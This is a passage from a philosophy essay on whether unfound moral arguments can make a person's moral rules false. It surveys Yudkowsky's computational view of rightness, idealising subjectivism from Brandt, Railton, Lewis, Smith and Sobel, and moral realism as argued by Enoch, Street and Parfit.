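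Another reader suggested that when Ann judges that Ben should do something, she is judging that it solves a certain problem, which is defined by the mental machinery she shares with Ben. This was definite enough for Ord to question. He objected that Ann can surely judge that a psychopathic murderer should stop killing, even if she knows that they don't share the machinery. He also asked how an act can "solve" a list of questions when it gives some people more fun and others less. Finally, he asked whether the problem is the one Ann would arrive at after all her thinking, or the one she has now, including an instruction to take account of anything that could convince her.

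Ord's last question matters most for unfound arguments. If the problem is the one Cindy has now, her rule is false by a standard she already accepts, since she is committed to hearing objections. If it is the one she would arrive at, her rule is false because of where her thinking would end, which she might not recognise as her own. Yudkowsky wrote of "a fixed question, or perhaps a fixed framework" that grows from a particular starting point and can revise what counts as an argument. That sounds more like the problem she has now, but it doesn't settle the question.

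### Extrapolated volition

A later account of the theory, under the name extrapolated volition, comes close to supplying Ord's sentence. What is right, for a given person at a given moment, is the result of extending that person's way of making decisions in three directions: more knowledge, more time to consider arguments, and better self-understanding and self-control. Arguments that work by hacking the brain don't count. (Coherent extrapolated volition, a related proposal, concerns what a powerful AI should aim at.)

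In an everyday example of the first direction, a friend asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator, but you find only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you think your friend would want it if they knew what was in there. As an example of the second, someone determined to take revenge on a rival family might change their mind after a long talk about what revenge does to societies. Similarly, someone who wants to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of kindness, might drop the idea after realizing how much of their motive was bitterness towards people who wear them.

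This is a large step back towards Ord's paraphrase. The account adds self-understanding and self-control, excludes brain-hacking, and ties the result to the person's actual mind, so the pill still doesn't make killing right. But a defender of the paraphrase could accept all of these additions. The part of Yudkowsky's objection that remains is mainly his point about explanation, that killing is wrong because of the victim's death rather than Bob's informed reluctance.

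Tying the result to one moment also has the odd consequence that one person can mean different things by "right" at different ages. Suppose an illness changes Bob between 20 and 40 in ways that neither the younger nor the older Bob would count as hearing an argument. He may then mean one result by "right" at 20 and another at 40. If he says at 40 that he used to be wrong about abortion, he would be judging his younger self by a standard the younger Bob didn't have. Chappell's complaint about Bob and Sally would then apply to Bob and his own past.

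### Is it *really* right?

The English philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that "good" can't mean the same as any description in natural terms. We can sensibly ask whether something that fits any such description is really good, but not whether something good is good. By the same test, "my computation favours this, but is it right?" looks like an open question, so the computation can't be what "right" means.

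Yudkowsky replied that "right" and "that big function" both refer to something the speaker can't put into words. With perfect knowledge, you could write both out in full and find that they were identical. *By Which It May Be Judged* adds that whether they are the same would feel like an open question even with the full description in front of you. You wouldn't recognise your own moral sense in it, just as an exact description of what the brain does when it sees blue doesn't look blue.

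This seems a good answer to Moore. "Is 19 × 103 equal to 1,957?" is an open question to anyone who hasn't done the multiplication, but the answer is yes. So the fact that a question feels open is only weak evidence that two things differ. But Yudkowsky's reply gives no reason to think that they are the same.

One commenter, TGGP, made a more practical objection. If a computer proved that TGGP would spend a lifetime cleaning outhouses after hearing all the arguments, TGGP would say "so much the worse" for the self that had heard them. Yudkowsky had taken a similar attitude to moral authorities outside humanity. He wrote that if a great light in the sky announced that pain was better than happiness, you would still have to decide whether to follow it.

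He can answer that the extrapolated TGGP is not an outside authority, because he reached his conclusion by steps that the present TGGP would accept as arguments. That is a reason to take the conclusion seriously, but it doesn't guarantee that the conclusion is right, since a long series of acceptable steps can lead to one that would have appalled the person at the start.

### Minds that no moral argument would move

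Yudkowsky's *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) claims that no argument on any subject can persuade every intelligent being, though some people expect a true moral argument to do so. In one mind, a transistor might switch to +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. Someone could build a nearly identical mind with a little grey man under the transistor, who climbs out at that moment and sets it to -3 volts, however good the argument is.

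He also gives a less fanciful example, in which you draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. A standard rule puts the chance that the next ball is red at (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 5/7. A mind that started with a different belief about the barrel could follow the laws of probability perfectly and arrive at 2/7. Nobody would conclude from this disagreement that there is no fact about what is in the barrel.

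Yudkowsky treats moral disagreement similarly. Three people come across a pie that nobody owns. Zaire wants all of it, Yancy proposes a third each, and Xannon thinks a fair division should give equal weight to everyone's idea of fairness. Yudkowsky sides with Yancy and thinks that Zaire's dissent makes no difference. Defining "fair" as "whatever everyone thinks is fair" would be circular, like defining a number as whatever anyone thinks is a number. The idea of equal division fixes what the conversation is about, as an axiom does in mathematics.

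Yudkowsky's extreme case is a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He says it isn't computing rightness at all, so it doesn't disagree with humans about what is right.

The comparison with the barrel fails here. If most of the balls are red, a mind that bets on 2/7 will lose money, and if it wants to win, it has failed by its own standards. But a competent paperclip maximiser can ignore moral arguments and still get exactly what it wants. Yudkowsky accepts this, so he can call what it does wrong without being able to say that it has made a mistake.

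### Does morality have anything like the pebbles?

Arithmetic has agreed rules and a way to check answers without trusting the calculator. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, argued in *Morality Isn't Logical* that moral reasoning has no comparable method. Once you have verified a proof in a consistent system, you can stop worrying that somebody will prove the opposite. But people often overturn moral arguments with other moral arguments, and nobody knows when it is safe to stop looking for more. For all we know, Dai wrote, someone thinking about fairness is on a "random walk" from one conclusion to the next. If so, the order in which they encounter the arguments might determine the conclusion they reach. This is also one of Chappell's objections.

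In the comments, Yudkowsky conceded that he hadn't given an exact description of morality that a computer could follow, and that his own moral arguments mostly appealed to reasons he hoped his readers shared. But he maintained that an exact description exists. A reply asked whether this meant anything more than that some algorithm describes how people think about morality. If that is all it meant, the claim is true but uninteresting, since Dai had already pointed out that the same is true of literary criticism.

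Another commenter defended Yudkowsky with the example of the Pythagoreans, ancient Greek thinkers who had no rigorous definition of a number and fell out over whether irrational numbers exist. Their confusion didn't make numbers themselves confused, and Euclid was later able to put the subject in order. Perhaps someone will do the same for morality. Dai didn't rule this out, and claimed only that nobody yet knows how to reason carefully about morality and that doing so may turn out to be impossible. When asked for another subject that might be like this, Dai suggested the question of which mathematical sets really exist.

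The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013), who regards ethics as applied logic, criticized both sides in *LessWrong on morality and logic*. He objected to Dai's argument on the grounds that logic includes inductive and probabilistic reasoning, where nobody expects a proof. He added that the existence of moral disputes proves little, since people also dispute evolution and climate change. He is right that Dai's standard of proof is too strict. But a person who doubts that a vaccine works can look at who fell ill in a trial, and Pigliucci doesn't say what a person who doubts a moral claim could look at.

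Pigliucci objected to Yudkowsky's view that logic needs axioms, and that neither logic nor physics makes life better than paperclips. He thinks the biology of conscious social animals does, so morality can't be logic "all the way down". One of his commenters suggested that the two men disagreed less than it appeared, because Yudkowsky could agree that biology explains why humans care about this computation and not some other. That seems right, but a difference remains. If biology also made life valuable, a change in human biology could make killing right, which is the same problem as in the pill example. Pigliucci might accept this for creatures with very different needs, but Yudkowsky can't.

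None of this supplies an independent check. One of Yudkowsky's readers illustrated the problem with Yudkowsky's own example. Suppose 90 per cent of your calculators say that 19 × 103 is 1,967, because they share a fault that adds ten. You could discover the fault by counting out pebbles, but the reader said that ethics has no equivalent method for checking the calculators.

Yudkowsky can answer part of this. On his theory there is no moral question beyond the one human minds contain, so an answer that every human would still give after complete reflection can't be the result of a shared fault. But nobody has reflected completely, so people can still share a fault. A majority that approved of slavery would have been like the calculators that display 1,967.

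It is also unclear what separates a wrong answer from an answer to a different question. A calculator that displays 1,959 could be a faulty multiplier, or a working machine that multiplies and then adds two. We can find out which by asking its maker. But nobody designed Bob's brain to answer a moral question, and the same brain produces both his mistakes and his insights, so we need some further standard to distinguish the computation from errors in carrying it out. Chappell doubted that the physical facts could make this distinction, since "it all depends how you abstract and idealize it". The best candidate Yudkowsky offers is Bob's own standards, such as the one he uses to discount his upbringing, but these help only where Bob has a standard that applies.

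Even if we could identify Bob's computation exactly, it might not produce an answer, because some programs run forever. One reader asked what would happen if the extrapolation never settled on an answer. Yudkowsky had already told another reader that an AI should act only where the results cohere. The equivalent answer about the meaning of "right" would be that there is no fact about what is right where the results don't cohere, so Cindy's rule could be neither true nor false.

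## What a fully informed person would want

Ord's paraphrase resembled theories that philosophers had been refining for decades, on which what is good for you depends on what you would want if you knew enough. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who compared two options by asking which one a person would prefer for its own sake if fully acquainted with both. Sobel gives two examples of why present wants aren't a good enough guide. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage is doomed. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, even though they would love it.

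*On the limits of idealized values* gives the common form of these theories, which Carlsmith calls idealising subjectivism. On this view, something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, *and because*, that person would have certain attitudes towards it, such as desires, judgements or plans, after some process of idealisation. The words "and because" exclude realism. A realist could agree that a fully informed Bob would approve of kindness, but only because he would know that it is good whatever anyone thinks. An idealising subjectivist would say that kindness is valuable relative to Bob because he would approve of it.

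Philosophers who accept this form disagree about what the idealised person gets to know, which matters for unfound arguments. If Bob receives every fact but no arguments, he could count as fully informed without encountering the argument against his rule, and the rule would then not be a mistake.

### Facts, logic and imagination

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive criticism based on all the available relevant facts and logic. In this test, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, and sees whether the desire remains. Brandt wanted the reflection to be free of value judgements, so nobody tells the person which desires are good, and a desire for anything can pass. He applied the test to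 actions and whole moral systems as well as desires, so his theory covers both a person's good and morality.

Brandt includes logic, so overlooking a consequence of one's beliefs can be a source of error. The meaning of "available" is less clear for an argument nobody has made. Its premises and the rules of inference are available, but nobody could look the argument up. The ban on value judgements also limits which arguments the therapy can supply. For Cindy, the therapy could include the arithmetic about the twenty tormented people and leave her to react, which is probably all she needs. For Bob, it could include a description of the violinist, but not the claim that pregnancy resembles that case in the ways that matter morally.

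Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, asks what an improved version of you would want you to want. He imagines an ordinary person, A, and an improved version, A+, who has "unqualified cognitive and imaginative powers" and complete factual knowledge of himself and his circumstances, including the relevant scientific laws. What is good for A is what A+ would want himself to want if he were about to take A's place. What A+ wants for himself as he is could be quite different. For example, he doesn't want to learn more because he has nothing left to learn, but he may well want A to be curious.

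Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He can't tell that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, so clear liquids are good for him.

Railton gives A+ knowledge of facts and laws. In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) takes this knowledge to be purely descriptive. But unlimited cognitive powers should let A+ draw every conclusion that follows from those facts. He is logically omniscient, like the reasoner in Hintikka's models, so he would find every deductive argument. Logic doesn't settle other arguments, such as the analogy between pregnancy and the violinist case. A+ would see every similarity and difference between the two, but his response would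 depend on what he cares about.

So far this is only a theory of what is good for Lonnie. To get a theory of right and wrong, Railton asks what it would be rational to approve of if everyone's interests counted equally and the information were full and vivid. The closer an act comes to that standard, the more right it is. Bob's rule about abortion is therefore false if it does badly by the standard, even if no argument would ever change Bob's mind. Railton accepts that someone could agree that their own behaviour is unjust and reply, "But what is that to me?" On this theory, an argument can help Bob discover that his rule is false, but it isn't part of what makes the rule false.

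Railton also describes how people can correct such errors without finding the argument. Lonnie might drink something clear, feel better, and want it the next time he is ill. Discontent can also build in a society that discounts one group's interests, even while everybody in it believes it is just. The resulting unrest may force the society to give that group more weight, and Railton cites the rebellions against feudalism and the movements for voting rights as examples. But he notes that the group may be too scattered, too weak or too frightened to act, or may have grown up not wanting what would be good for it. A rule like Cindy's harms people who don't exist until someone follows it. They can hardly organise against it beforehand, so somebody probably does have to find the argument against rules of that kind.

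Strictly speaking, Railton's theory doesn't fit Carlsmith's definition. Railton holds that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings make clear liquids good for him, and that these facts also explain what Lonnie-Plus would want. He compares this to radioactive decay, where an ideally informed physicist might put the chance of some event at one in five because that is the objective chance, but the physicist's judgement doesn't explain the chance. Sobel still counts Railton among the subjectivists. This seems reasonable, since the facts include Lonnie's own psychology, and different things would be good for Lonnie if he were made differently.

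David Lewis, another American philosopher, wrote his version for a 1989 symposium, later reissued as Lewis (2009), *Dispositional theories of value*. He proposed that a thing of the right sort is a value exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. This is a theory of value in general, based on "our" attitudes, and Lewis lists who "we" are as one of the questions it raises. If Bob and Sally would respond differently under ideal conditions, whether something is a value can depend on which of them "we" includes.

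According to Sobel, the only improvement Lewis requires is a completely accurate imagination, so the idealised person needn't know every truth. This leaves less room for arguments than Brandt's or Railton's accounts do, but it leaves some, because certain arguments work by getting people to imagine something. If Bob vividly imagined waking up attached to the violinist, he would have about half of Thomson's argument. He would still have to think of comparing that case with pregnancy, and he could imagine both cases perfectly without making the comparison.

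### What everyone would want

The Australian philosopher Michael Smith came to the subject through a puzzle he set out in the same symposium, Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), *Dispositional Theories of Value*. Moral judgements seem to express beliefs. They also seem to be necessarily connected to motivation, so that someone who judges an act right has at least some motive to do it. But motives require desires, and it is hard to see how a belief could guarantee a desire.

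Smith's answer in *The Moral Problem* (1994) was about reasons for action, including moral reasons. He held that to call something desirable is to say that people would want it for its own sake if their desires were immune to reasoned criticism. Such people would make no mistakes about means to ends, would have vividly imagined what they want, and would have general desires that fit together. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith 2024) restates this answer and partly rejects it.

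Smith saw that two people could meet all these conditions and still want different things, so he also required that every possible person who met them would want the same things. Agreement among actual people wouldn't be enough, because it could be an accident. If everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, a morality based on that agreement would be different in a world where people wanted something else.

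Of the four theories, this one gives arguments the largest role. Smith held that people are incoherent if they believe something is desirable and don't want it. So when an argument changes what they believe is desirable, their desires should change too. He expected moral arguments to get better, and people to agree more, as religion lost influence and critical thinking improved. On this view, Bob's rule is false if all ideal reasoners would drop it after going through the arguments. But if ideal reasoners would never agree on anything, then nothing is desirable in Smith's sense, and there is no moral truth for Bob to have missed.

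### Could anyone be fully informed?

Sobel criticised these theories before he defended them. He argued in 1994 that full information would include knowing what each of your possible first kisses would be like. After the first few, you could no longer experience a kiss as your first. Wiping your memory after each kiss would make the next one new again, but then you would never have all of them in mind to compare. In 1995, Connie Rosati similarly doubted that one idealised self could compare all the lives open to a person.

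This objection is less damaging to a theory that improves people by argument than to one that improves them by experience, because following one proof rarely stops anybody from following the next. But many moral arguments depend on a fresh reaction to a case. Bob might judge the violinist case one way if he heard it without knowing how Thomson would use it, and another way if he already knew, and he can hear it for the first time only once. Railton hoped that we could work out what A+ wants by imagining A's beliefs changing a few at a time. He conceded that this works only if the order of the changes makes no difference, which he called a big "if".

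Even if a fully informed version of you could exist, you might still ask why you should care what it wants. Zhuang raises this objection to Railton with the example of David, who is miserable in a foreign country and about to turn on the radio, though it has only boring news. He doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment, and idealised David would want him to go. Zhuang considers three explanations of why David should care what idealised David wants, and rejects them all.

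- We can't tell what idealised David would want unless we already know that music is good for David. In that case the theory is circular.
- We infer it from David's present love of music. Then his good depends on his state of mind, and Railton wanted it to be independent.
- David would come to love music once idealised, but at present he has no feeling for it. Then it is unclear why he has any reason to go.

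Railton has good answers to the first two objections. How we find out that the festival is good for David is a separate question from what makes it good for him. And Railton wanted people's good to be independent of their opinions about it, which is compatible with its depending on their tastes. The third objection is harder to answer, and is much the same as TGGP's refusal to defer to a future self who cleans outhouses. Railton replies that if people became vividly convinced that their fully informed selves wouldn't want them to pursue something, most of them would feel that this counted against pursuing it. He admits that reason and logic may not require them to feel this way, so he has little to say to someone who doesn't.

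Rosati later proposed a version of the theory that requires the person's consent. As Sobel describes it, the desires that count are those we would have under conditions we ourselves find authoritative, at least when we are sober and aware. On that view, an unfound argument can show that Bob is wrong only if Bob, thinking clearly, would accept that hearing such arguments improves his judgement. Most people would accept this in general but might want exceptions for particular arguments, and then someone has to decide which are reasonable.

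### Why improve a watch that can't be wrong?

The Israeli philosopher David Enoch asked a more basic question in "Why Idealize?" (2005), which Sobel sets out in detail. If people's attitudes create value, as subjectivists think, why should anyone improve those attitudes first? If you use a watch to tell the time, it makes sense to charge the battery and clean the mechanism, because the time doesn't depend on your watch. But if the time were simply whatever your watch showed, a dying battery couldn't make the watch wrong, and you would have no reason to replace the battery. Enoch thinks subjectivists are in this second position.

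Subjectivists could reply that improved attitudes give more plausible answers about what is good for people. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument but says it isn't enough, because one can construct any number of theories that give the answers one wants. Subjectivists could also reply, following Lewis, that people already trust their desires more when they can picture the options clearly. Enoch thinks people do this because they believe, perhaps falsely, that values exist independently of them and that a clear picture helps them see those values.

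He does allow subjectivists one reply, which is to admit that they are revising the ordinary idea of value instead of describing it. Sobel points out that Brandt, Railton and Lewis all offered their theories as revisions, so the objection applies to fewer theories than it seems to.

Another reply is to compare values with colours. Many philosophers think that being red is a matter of looking red to people, but they don't conclude that a white wall becomes red under a red lamp. They can say that colour depends on how things look in daylight to people with normal eyesight. So a property can depend on human responses without depending on all of them. This shows that the watch isn't the only model, but it doesn't establish which responses should count for values. People have a settled practice of checking colours in daylight, but no equally settled practice for deciding which arguments Bob should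 hear before his verdict on abortion counts.

Sobel's own reply uses the example of an ice cream taste test. To find out which flavour you like best, careful testers might have you cleanse your palate between samples, make sure you're equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case leftover toothpaste spoils the first sample. They don't need any view about which flavour you ought to prefer. They only want you to taste what each flavour is really like, which is a fact independent of your preferences but not a fact about value.

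He thinks idealisation does the same for desires in general. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it, and that marriage isn't available. A desire she would still have if she accurately understood its object is more truly a desire for that object. A subjectivist can prefer such desires for this reason, without assuming anything about what is good for her.

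This seems a good answer for sweethearts and pineapple, and it extends to some arguments, such as the one in Cindy's case. She favours her rule about average welfare without realising that following it would mean adding ten more tormented people to the original ten, and the arithmetic corrects her false picture of the rule. Giovanni, however, may already have an accurate picture of the suit, the drowning child and the distant one. An argument shows him that his three beliefs about drowning children and expensive suits can't all be true, so he must give up at least one. Sobel's reply explains why Giovanni should picture his options accurately, but not why his verdict after hearing the argument should count for more than his verdict before.

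Carlsmith similarly suspects that idealising subjectivism appeals to people partly because they mistake hard cases for easy ones. In his easiest case, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot built by mischievous aliens. Learning this would correct Alfred's mistake without changing his aims. Most of the other cases cited in favour of idealisation, including Cindy's and Giovanni's, are harder because the process has to settle what the person's aims are.

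Sobel mentions a second justification that would cover more arguments. Following Hume, one could say that the role of reason is to discover what is true and false, and that desires are neither. Reason could then add nothing more to a desire formed with complete and accurate information. That information would include logical truths, so this justification would cover every logically valid argument. Sobel sets the idea aside because subjectivists don't seem to have had it in mind. Lewis asked only for accurate imagination, and the English philosopher Bernard Williams only for the absence of false beliefs. But a subjectivist who wants to say that Bob is wrong because of an unfound argument has a good reason to reconsider this justification.

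Enoch also argued that because subjectivists want a person's good to engage that person as they are now, they should start from people's actual desires. Sobel replies that people don't usually feel alienated from the desires they would have if they knew more. Visitors to a town, for example, ask locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange to avoid asking for fear of the desires the answer might produce. People also sometimes feel alienated from their actual desires, so deferring to all of those wouldn't achieve what Enoch wants. Enoch did not concede in his answer, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

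### Two philosophers who have heard everything

Smith now thinks that part of his 1994 theory failed, because he had no good reason to expect ideal reasoners to agree. He illustrates the problem, which he credits to Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, with two excellent imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Each considers the other's premises, finds satisfying grounds for rejecting them, and works towards reflective equilibrium. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who thinks that right and wrong depend on principles nobody could reasonably reject.

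If there is a moral truth for Shinger and Shcanlon to find, at least one of them must be reasoning from bad premises. But we can't pick out the bad premises without knowing what is desirable, and we were supposed to learn that from the agreement of ideal reasoners. In 1994 Smith tried to disqualify reasoners guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance, but he now says that he couldn't identify either fault without assuming the answer. Shinger and Shcanlon have already heard and rejected each other's arguments, so it is hard to see what kind of unfound argument could bring them to agree.

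Smith's new theory starts from the idea of an agent, a being that acts on its desires and its beliefs about how to satisfy them. Some agents are better at this than others, just as some parasites are better at living off their hosts, so we can rank agents without making any moral assumptions. An ideal agent does what it has most reason to do, and would still do so if circumstances were somewhat different.

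Suppose an agent's reasons depend only on what it happens to want once its desires fit together. Such an agent is fragile, because it may want things today that ruin its chances of getting what it wants next year, and other agents may get in its way. Smith argues that agents would be much less fragile if they all wanted everyone to have the abilities that agency requires, and wanted not to interfere with anyone's use of them. He concludes that every ideal agent has these two desires, so everyone has a reason to help and a reason not to interfere, whatever else they want, but may otherwise live as they like.

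If this argument works, it is a striking example of one that went unfound, because everyone capable of having reasons had these two all along. But Smith acknowledges that he hasn't shown that his conception of an ideal agent is the best one. It is also unclear why anyone should want to be an ideal agent. A tapeworm can be an excellent parasite, but that alone gives nobody a reason to promote excellence in tapeworms. A selfish person who reliably gets what they want might likewise see no reason to promote excellence in agents.

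Smith himself says that the two reasons are also very vague. They conflict in the violinist case, where there is a reason to help the violinist and a reason not to interfere with the person he is plugged into. Smith suggests that people could make the reasons more precise by agreeing on social rules, or could go back to reflective equilibrium, starting from these two reasons instead of their firmest moral convictions.

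### Doing without the ideal self

Other subjectivists would prefer a simpler theory. In *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (2024), Marko Jurjako argues that all of a person's reasons come from their own desires, and uses idealisation to work out which reasons are decisive. In *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life* (2026), Reitsma objects that Jurjako makes subjectivism too complicated, and that a simpler version can solve the puzzle that led him to idealise.

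Subjectivists can manage without idealised desires. Donald Hubin's theory, which Sobel discusses, gives authority only to the intrinsic desires that people actually have. If you are disappointed when you get what you thought you wanted, that is a sign that you never wanted it for its own sake. Moral rules can still be false on this theory. Cindy's rule about average welfare could be a bad summary of what she already cares about, and her horror at the twenty tormented people would be evidence of that. But an argument could only help Bob see the basic concerns he already has, not show him that he should have one he lacks.

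Reitsma's other objection applies to subjectivists with or without an ideal self. Suppose you are exhausted and have a reason to go straight to bed, but a stronger one to tuck in your toddler first. For Jurjako, both reasons come from your desires, one from your sleepiness and the other from your concern for the child. Reitsma argues that realists have good grounds for thinking this leaves out the experience that makes realism attractive. It seems to many parents that their child's welfare matters whether or not they care about it, and that their concern is a response to it. However well informed the parent becomes, the subjectivist still has to say that the child's welfare gives the parent a reason because the parent would care about it.

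## Moral realism: unfound arguments as undiscovered evidence

The parents Reitsma describes think like moral realists when they feel that their child's welfare would matter even if they didn't care about it. Suppose Bob would give up his rule about abortion after hearing every argument. A realist would say that Bob would give up the rule because it is false, and that it would be false even if he never gave it up.

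Under moral realism, an unfound moral argument is much like an unfound proof. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was already false when researchers began to rely on it in 1999, and it would have stayed false even if nobody had ever refuted it. If Thomson's argument is good, Bob's rule was also false before 1971, and her violinist example gave people evidence that it was false.

Enoch defends a strong form of this view, which *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism* (Enoch 2009) calls Robust Realism. It holds, roughly, that some moral truths are perfectly objective and don't reduce to natural facts, such as facts about what people want. It claims only that some such truths exist, so other values could still be local to a culture.

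Evidence can mislead, and if arguments are evidence, a good one can lead someone away from the truth. Suppose total welfare is in fact what matters. A believer in the total rule hears about the 2,000 people at +1, finds the conclusion absurd, and switches to Cindy's average rule. They have responded sensibly to an argument and are now further from the truth. They may need to hear the argument about the twenty tormented people to return to the total rule.

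Some moral truths might also be impossible to discover by argument. Enoch sees no reason to assume that people can discover all of them. Idealising subjectivists can't accept this possibility, because on their view a rule that would survive all possible reflection is not a mistake.

### Why people disagree

Moral realists hold that moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks, so it may seem odd that people disagree about them so much. Sampson's *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement* summarizes the standard realist explanation, which is that most people are not very good at moral inquiry. They get the facts wrong, fail to imagine other people's lives, and believe what suits them. Some moral questions may also have no definite answer.

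Enoch puts particular weight on self-interest. The philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger think that people should give almost all their money to famine relief, and that failing to do so is almost as bad as murder. If they are right, accepting their view would mean giving up either most of what you own or your belief that you are a decent person, so it is unsurprising that most people reject it. Enoch adds that moral views often line up with interests. For instance, it would have been surprising if the American South had thought slavery wrong and the North had thought it acceptable. Mathematicians usually have much less at stake in whether a conjecture is true, and they disagree less.

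People's interests can also keep them from finding an argument. Slaveholders had little reason to look for objections to slavery and strong reasons to ignore people who raised them. But the difficulty of search alone gives no reason to expect moral errors to favour the people who make them. For example, nobody had a financial stake in whether Cindy considered populations with negative averages. Where moral views follow interests closely, motivated reasoning is probably the better explanation, and a new argument may change few minds.

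Factual mistakes can't explain all the remaining disagreement either. Enoch finds it very unlikely that a Nazi would come to believe in human rights after a lesson on the physiology of pain. Unfound arguments add to the realist's explanation here, because an argument can correct a person who already has the facts.

### Which arguments from disagreement this answers

Enoch distinguishes ten ways of arguing from disagreement that realism is false, or at least unjustified. Unfound arguments help the realist answer about half of them.

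| Argument against realism | Do unfound arguments help to answer it? |
|---|---|
| It is arrogant to call another culture's morality mistaken, so it isn't mistaken. | They aren't needed. Arrogance may be a reason to keep quiet, but it isn't evidence. |
| The ancient Greeks accepted slavery and we don't, so there is no truth about it. | Yes. The Greeks could have been wrong without being stupid. |
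| Moral truths would be self-evident or easy to deduce, so nobody would disagree about them. | Yes. A deduction can be short and still hard to find. |
| The best explanation of disagreement is that moral views reflect ways of life, not truths. | Partly. They give the realist one more explanation. |
| Agreement would have supported realism, and there isn't enough of it. | Hardly. Agreement that may come later is no support now. |
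| Communities that apply "wrong" to very different acts may mean different things by it. | No. The realist needs a theory of what "wrong" refers to. |
| People have duties only where they have suitable motives, and their motives differ too much. | No. Enoch rejects the link between duties and motives. |
| There is no method for settling moral disputes. | Partly. The methods may work but need arguments that nobody has found. |
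| Two people could disagree although neither has reasoned badly. | Only while there are arguments they haven't heard. |
| Nobody can explain how people's moral beliefs would come to match independent truths. | No. |

Disagreement among moral philosophers is harder for a realist to explain than disagreement among the general public, because philosophers have the time to check the facts, examine their own biases and read one another's arguments. A realist could say that they are all missing some further argument. That might be true, but a realist could say the same about any lasting dispute, so it explains very little until somebody produces the argument.

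Sampson replies instead that arguments from disagreement undermine themselves. One of them relies on the principle that you should suspend judgement, or move well towards the other view, when someone as able and well informed as you disagrees. But able and well-informed philosophers disagree about that principle, so anyone who follows it should suspend judgement about it. David Christensen, who defends the principle, accepts that people can't at present be confident of it, though it may still be true. Sampson's reply weakens the argument against realism but doesn't give anyone a reason to believe in moral truths.

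Enoch's reply concerns people who disagree without any visible error. Joan and John separately do the same long calculation and get different results, though both are careful, sober and well rested. You would conclude that at least one of them had made a mistake, even if you couldn't find it, because you already believe that the calculation has only one answer. Similarly, Dana might think the state should criminalise certain drugs and Dan might think it shouldn't, though neither has made a mistake anyone can point to. A realist, who believes that this question also has only one answer, can conclude that at least one of them is mistaken.

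This works only for people who have some other reason to be realists. Enoch argues elsewhere that there is one, since we can't sincerely deliberate about what to do without believing there are truths about it. But he concedes that for someone still undecided, a disagreement in which nobody seems to be at fault counts somewhat against realism.

### The coherent Caligula

Realists and idealising subjectivists can agree that Bob is wrong, and even about which argument would show it. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street notes that an antirealist can easily allow someone to be mistaken about a particular judgement, since the truth may depend on what they would think in reflective equilibrium. Antirealists deny that any truth about values is independent of everything people think or would think on reflection. A case that separates the two views must therefore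 involve someone who has finished reflecting.

The American philosopher Allan Gibbard invented the ideally coherent Caligula, an imaginary version of the Roman emperor whose overriding aim is to make other people suffer. Sharon Street, also an American philosopher, has often used the example. This Caligula has heard every argument, knows exactly what his victims feel, and reasons without error. None of his other desires conflicts with his aim. The example raises the question of whether he could still be wrong.

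Realists say that Caligula could be wrong even if his views were coherent. The English philosopher Derek Parfit held that some things matter regardless of what anyone wants, and that a person who doesn't care about them is making a mistake, much like someone who ignores evidence. Enoch observes that there are plenty of crazy but consistent views in physics and mathematics, and nobody concludes from this that those subjects have no truths.

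Street says that a coherent Caligula is entirely possible and would have conclusive reason to torture people for fun. She can add that the rest of us have excellent reasons to stop him. Yudkowsky can go further and call the torture wrong, but he can't say that Caligula has made a mistake, just as he can't say that of the paperclip maximiser.

Perhaps, though, no such person could exist. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that certain moral judgements are true from every possible practical standpoint. If so, Caligula must have missed an argument, as Bob did. Street doesn't think any such argument exists.

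It can be hard to tell whether an imaginary person is coherent. Parfit described a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Chappell discusses Street's point that this man might be in conflict with himself, because he would willingly schedule an agonising operation for a Tuesday and then regret it when Tuesday came. Chappell proposes a different reading of the example. But Caligula doesn't seem to have this conflict, since he wants other people to suffer every day.

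Most people will feel that Caligula is making some kind of mistake, and realists treat this feeling as evidence for realism. It is weak evidence, because people who simply hated cruelty would probably feel the same way even if realism were false. The supposed mistake also does Caligula no harm, since he gets everything he wants.

Being able to say that Caligula is mistaken might also help the realist less than it seems to. In *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), Justin Clarke-Doane agrees with the philosopher Timothy Williamson that realism about value takes little to establish. But he denies that it gives realists all they have wanted, because knowing the moral facts doesn't settle what to do. Caligula could accept as a fact that torture is wrong and still go on torturing.

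Caligula has heard every argument, so an unfound argument can't explain his error. A realist has to say that he started from the wrong values and that flawless reasoning didn't correct them. But then we need some reason to think that our own starting values were better.

### Where our starting points came from

Street's Darwinian dilemma is an argument that moral realists can't satisfactorily explain how evolution's influence on our values relates to the moral truths they believe in. It starts from the claim that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. Creatures that saw an action's danger as a reason to do it would soon have died out. Nearly everywhere, people think that their own survival matters, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. Natural selection would have favoured these attitudes. If humans had evolved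 to be more like lions, men might feel that killing another man's children was sometimes called for.

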